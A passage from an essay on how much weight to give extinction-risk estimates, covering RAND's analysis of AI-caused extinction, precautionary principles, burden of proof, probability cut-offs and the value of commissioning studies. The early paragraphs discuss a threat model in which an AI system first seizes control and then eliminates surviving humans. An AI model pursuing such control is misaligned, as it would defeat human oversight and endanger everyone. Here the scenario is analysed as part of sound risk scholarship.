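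The study also found that, to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to aim at it, control important physical systems, get people to help without being found out, and be able to keep running after people were gone. Researchers can look for signs of each requirement, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can say what evidence would bear on the danger. But the first requirement may be too strict, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die even if the AI has no particular wish to kill them.

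In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had looked at the steps in the wrong order. The Observatory expects an AI system to take control first, after which people could no longer organise resistance and the system could take as long as it liked to remove the survivors, even billions of years. The 800,000 people left after a pandemic would be much less of an obstacle to such a system than to one that had to finish quickly. This is a good reply to RAND's arithmetic, but it depends entirely on the loss of control, the step over which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most.

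The more likely RAND's researchers were to find a convincing pathway if one existed, the more their failure to find one should lower someone's estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a workable pathway exists. If the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of finding it, their failure should reduce that figure to about 2 per cent. If they had only a 20 per cent chance, it should fall to about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument supports the lower chance of success, since a weak chess player who can't see how to checkmate an opponent learns little about what a champion could do. But it can't justify ignoring the search altogether. The search would be irrelevant only if human analysts had no chance of finding a workable pathway, and in that case the story about Sable couldn't be evidence that one exists.

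## The standard for believing and the standard for acting

Suppose a biologist thinks a new laboratory technique has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction, but can say little about how it would do so. She might keep the estimate to herself, give it to a newspaper, ask a foundation to pay for a study, or ask her government to ban the technique. The support for her estimate is the same in each case, but a mistake would harm different people, and to very different degrees.

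### Four uses of one number

A private credence needs the least explanation. The biologist has to expect something, and she should keep her probability consistent with her other credences and revise it as evidence comes in, but she doesn't need to explain it to anyone.

A probability stated publicly needs more, because other people may misread it or rely on it without knowing that it began as a hunch. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15 per cent. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling it optimism. They ask forecasters to publish their method and evidence with every forecast. The biologist could do so in a sentence, by saying that she has no calculation and is guessing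 from her experience with the technique. She can state her number publicly without better support, as long as she is honest about how little she has.

A foundation that pays for a study can't spend that money elsewhere, so it needs some reason to investigate this danger before others. But it can't sensibly demand a full explanation first, since the study is supposed to produce one. It might even fund a quiet study of a hunch that would be irresponsible to print in a newspaper, so research does not always need more explanation than a public statement.

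A burdensome rule usually needs the strongest evidence, but not every ban is burdensome. Scientists could give up mirror bacteria without losing much, and might reasonably do so on weaker evidence than a government would want before spending billions on research. The standard rises with the burden an action imposes, the difficulty of reversing it, and the number of people who bear that burden without having agreed to it.

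The biologist's credence should stay the same whichever of these she has in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains why science and regulation treat errors differently. A scientist who wrongly reports that a chemical causes disease adds a falsehood that later research may build on, whereas a regulator who wrongly calls it safe may let people be poisoned. Many philosophers conclude that regulators should accept more false alarms. One proposal would go further and assign a danger a higher probability than the same evidence would support elsewhere. Critics object that this would distort people's beliefs over time, and they seem right. An official who raises 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 to be safe, and then also acts at a cautious threshold, has counted caution twice. It is clearer to keep the probability the same and lower the threshold for acting.

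### Justifying a number to the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work, and think they may help companies make their own decisions. But they argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts people because of a probability therefore has to be able to explain that probability to them, and can get the explanation only from the forecaster.

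Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Companies and researchers who would lose from the rule could ask why the risk is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in a million. Telling them that 1 in 1,000 was the median answer in a survey gives them no reason to accept it. The argument would apply even if the estimate happened to be right, because the number would still be a guess.

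Governments act on expert judgements that most citizens can't follow, such as a regulator's approval of a drug. But someone who doubts the regulator can look at the trials or at how its earlier approvals turned out. Someone who doubts an estimate of the probability that a new technology will cause extinction has no trials or past outcomes to check.

A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting its development is unnecessary, and have even less basis for claiming that it would probably increase the risk. A government that declines to act is relying on an estimate too. If it would support a ban at 1 in 100 and oppose one at 1 in 10,000, then by doing nothing it bets that the risk is closer to 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader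 asked why governments shouldn't also choose policies that would help if the risk is high.

The essay answers this in a footnote explaining why it discusses only how estimates might be too high. People use high estimates to argue for restrictions, so those people must justify the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask the same of anyone who used a low estimate to argue for restrictions.

This is a reasonable answer about who should argue first for a restriction, but it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, which needs its own evidence. It also treats freedom as belonging mainly to the people a rule would restrict. Under the traditional *harm principle*, a state may limit someone's liberty to prevent harm to others, and some philosophers extend this to severe harms that are scientifically plausible but have no known probability. People living near the biologist's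 laboratory never agreed to the risk, and they can also ask for a justification.

The two sides might therefore share the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal in which those who want a restriction give some evidence of serious harm, and those who want to go ahead supply information about safety. Requiring a company to show that its product is safe gives it a reason to study the product, which it might prefer not to do if regulators presumed the product was safe.

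The philosopher Daniel Steel finds that, historically, governments have often done serious damage by responding late to early warnings, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation or only a mild measure, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. That is a good reason not to wait for proof. But in cases like asbestos, people were already falling ill when the warnings came, so the record supports acting on early evidence of harm more than acting on a probability given without a causal explanation.

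A second reader raised a problem separate from legitimacy. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, and a probability of doom doesn't include that. If people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be foolish. For AI, it is hard even to say what the risk would be if nobody tried to reduce it, since companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that.

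Probabilities can be useful for AI policy, contrary to what the reader concluded, because people can estimate the risk with and without a rule. But they need a causal pathway to make those estimates. Someone who knows only the biologist's total of 1 in 1,000 can't tell how much a national ban on her technique would reduce it. The ban might remove nearly all of the risk if only laboratories in that country could use the technique, and almost none if the work would move abroad.

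### What counts as a plausible threat

Governments already have a principle for acting against unproven dangers. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science offered a more general version in 2005, calling for action against morally unacceptable harm "that is scientifically plausible but uncertain" (quoted in the New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*).

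That definition doesn't require a probability, so it relies mainly on the word "plausible" to exclude far-fetched dangers. Governments and international bodies have not agreed on how much that word should exclude. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), versions of the principle differ mainly in the degree of scientific uncertainty that can prompt action. In its 2000 guidance, the European Commission asked for a preliminary scientific evaluation that gives "reasonable grounds for concern".

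The philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. These might show that the threat is coherent, resembles something known or has a precedent, or that the hypothesis is simple, precise or good at explaining things. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, so people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. The black holes that critics feared at the Large Hadron Collider might be an example. A threat can be plausible in Resnik's sense whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

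On the five-grade scale, a bare number would fail Resnik's test, and so would a named hazard with no argument. A possible story might pass if it has a good analogy or precedent, but the time of carols would not. A supported pathway should pass easily.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, makes plausibility one of four conditions for using the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The outcomes must be realistic, their probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the worst outcomes of the rejected options must be unacceptable, and people must care relatively little about the gains they give up. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but an expensive ban often fails the last condition because people care about the medicines or income they would lose.

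A precautionary rule can forbid everything if it has no test of plausibility. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes any option with a nonzero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Combined with regularity, the principle that every possible outcome has a nonzero probability, his rule would exclude every option, since humanity might die out whatever people do.

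Steel avoids this by requiring consistency, meaning that the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. A ban on research into dangerous viruses might prevent a fatal laboratory accident, but it might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine that humanity will need. If a mere possibility of extinction were enough, the principle would forbid both the research and the ban. Steel recommends the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids such contradictions. To meet it, people have to compare how the research could cause a disaster with how the ban could.

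### Probabilities small enough to ignore

Another way to keep far-fetched dangers out of decisions is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to solve the St Petersburg paradox. The paradox concerns a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 ducats if heads comes up on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Each possible length of the game adds one ducat to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, yet nobody would give up everything they own to play. If players ignore the very long runs of tails, the expected prize is modest.

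The idea also has roots in ordinary statistical reasoning. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, lists the Marquis de Condorcet and Émile Borel among many thinkers who held that people can treat events of very high probability as practically certain. Thorstad's essay on the nontrivial probability gambit reports the cut-offs that some of them proposed, about 1 in 100,000 for Condorcet and 1 in 1 million for Borel. The modern philosopher Bradley Monton sets his cut-off at 5 in 10^16, or 1 in 2,000 trillion. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake, because otherwise they will probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

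Condorcet's cut-off is 20 billion times Monton's, so anyone who uses a cut-off has to explain the choice. None of these cut-offs would settle the main disputes about extinction. Condorcet's would exclude only asteroids and exploding stars from Ord's table, and Monton's would exclude nothing. A cut-off matters more for arguments that use the gambit repeatedly, since even Monton would ignore a conclusion that requires eight independent claims to be true, each with a probability of 1 per cent.

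A more serious objection is that the result depends on how people group risks. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the point that anyone can divide a risk into pieces as small as they like. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is well above Borel's cut-off. Spread evenly over the days of a century, it is about 1 in 36 million a day, which is below the cut-off. A government that applied Borel's rule to each day's risk separately would therefore never act on nuclear war.

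People can divide the benefits of action in the same way. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If a million people each gave $1,000, each donor's share of that chance would be 1 in 100 billion, and all of them could excuse themselves from giving under Borel's rule.

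Greaves and MacAskill also argue that one in a million isn't too small to care about, since that is roughly the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of something enormous. The reply seems fair, because wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort and people drive thousands of times.

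Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes a further problem with rounding to zero: someone who treats a possibility as having no chance won't bet on it, however good the terms. But giving up the cut-off also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that people have to choose among several unattractive views. Roughly, a reckless view would trade any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough prize, and a timid one would pass up an enormous prize to avoid a tiny extra risk.

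A better reason to ignore some small probabilities is that nobody can estimate them. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good grounds for treating very low probabilities as zero. On that approach, a 1 in 10 million chance of winning a lottery belongs in a calculation, because anyone can count the tickets. But a guess that the chance of an alien invasion is 1 in 10 million may be no better than a guess of 1 in 10 billion. The weakness is that people could ignore dangers just because they haven't studied them, so the approach works best where someone has at least tried to find out more.

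### Paying to find out

Suppose the biologist's technique is dangerous only if a particular pathway works. She estimates a 1 in 100 chance that it works and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance that someone sets it off and everyone dies. Together these give a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, though neither estimate has much support. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, not counting people who might have lived later. A ban would remove the whole risk but cost $20 trillion in lost medicines and industry. A $1 billion study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the pathway if it works, and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't.

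| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ban the technique now | $20 trillion |
| Do nothing | $8 trillion |
| Pay for the study, and ban only if it raises the alarm | about $2.8 trillion |

The ban is not justified at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and would be only if the risk were above 1 in 400. The study is well worth doing. An alarm would raise the chance that the pathway works to about 14 per cent and the risk of extinction to about 1 in 72, which would easily justify the ban. If the study found nothing, the risk would fall to about 1 in 4,700.

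The study is valuable because its result could change the decision. Suppose instead that the biologist knew the pathway worked and was unsure only whether the risk was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 667, with an even chance of each. Her overall estimate would still be 1 in 1,000, but the expected loss would be $4 trillion or $12 trillion, both less than the cost of the ban, so learning which was right would be worth nothing. A funder who hears only "1 in 1,000" can't tell these cases apart. To justify a study, the biologist needs at least a possible story definite enough to test.

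The case for the study also depends on guesses that could be wrong. If the pathway's chance of working is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100, the expected loss would be below $20 trillion even after an alarm. The study would then be worth paying for only as a first step towards a better one.

The value placed on the outcome matters as much as the probability. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger, the ban is worth its cost at any risk above 1 in 400,000. The government should then ban the technique even if a study finds nothing, so it has no reason to pay for the study. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such calculations can make extinction everyone's top priority whatever the evidence. People who would bear the $20 trillion cost could reasonably reject a ban that rests on two guesses and a disputed value for people who don't yet exist.

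A government also has options between commissioning a study and imposing a permanent ban. In *Prudent precaution* (2008), the Health Council of the Netherlands objects to equating precaution with prohibition, and lists restrictions, conditions, safer alternatives and further research among the options. The economist Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence for a measure that is likely to produce more evidence. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that decision-makers who expect to learn more should give extra value to options they can reverse. This is an argument for a temporary pause, since a government can lift it, whereas extinction is irreversible.

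Molecular biologists tried such a pause in the same year, when eleven of them proposed in *Science* that researchers put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because the results might be hazardous. They had no proof of harm and gave up only some of their own work for a time. Researchers used the pause to study the dangers, and in February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California judged the dangers manageable and let the experiments resume with safeguards. Twenty years later, two biologists reported that scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Critics complain that European law on genetically modified organisms still reflects the fears of the 1970s, so a government that pauses a technology to learn about it should also set a date for reviewing the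 pause.
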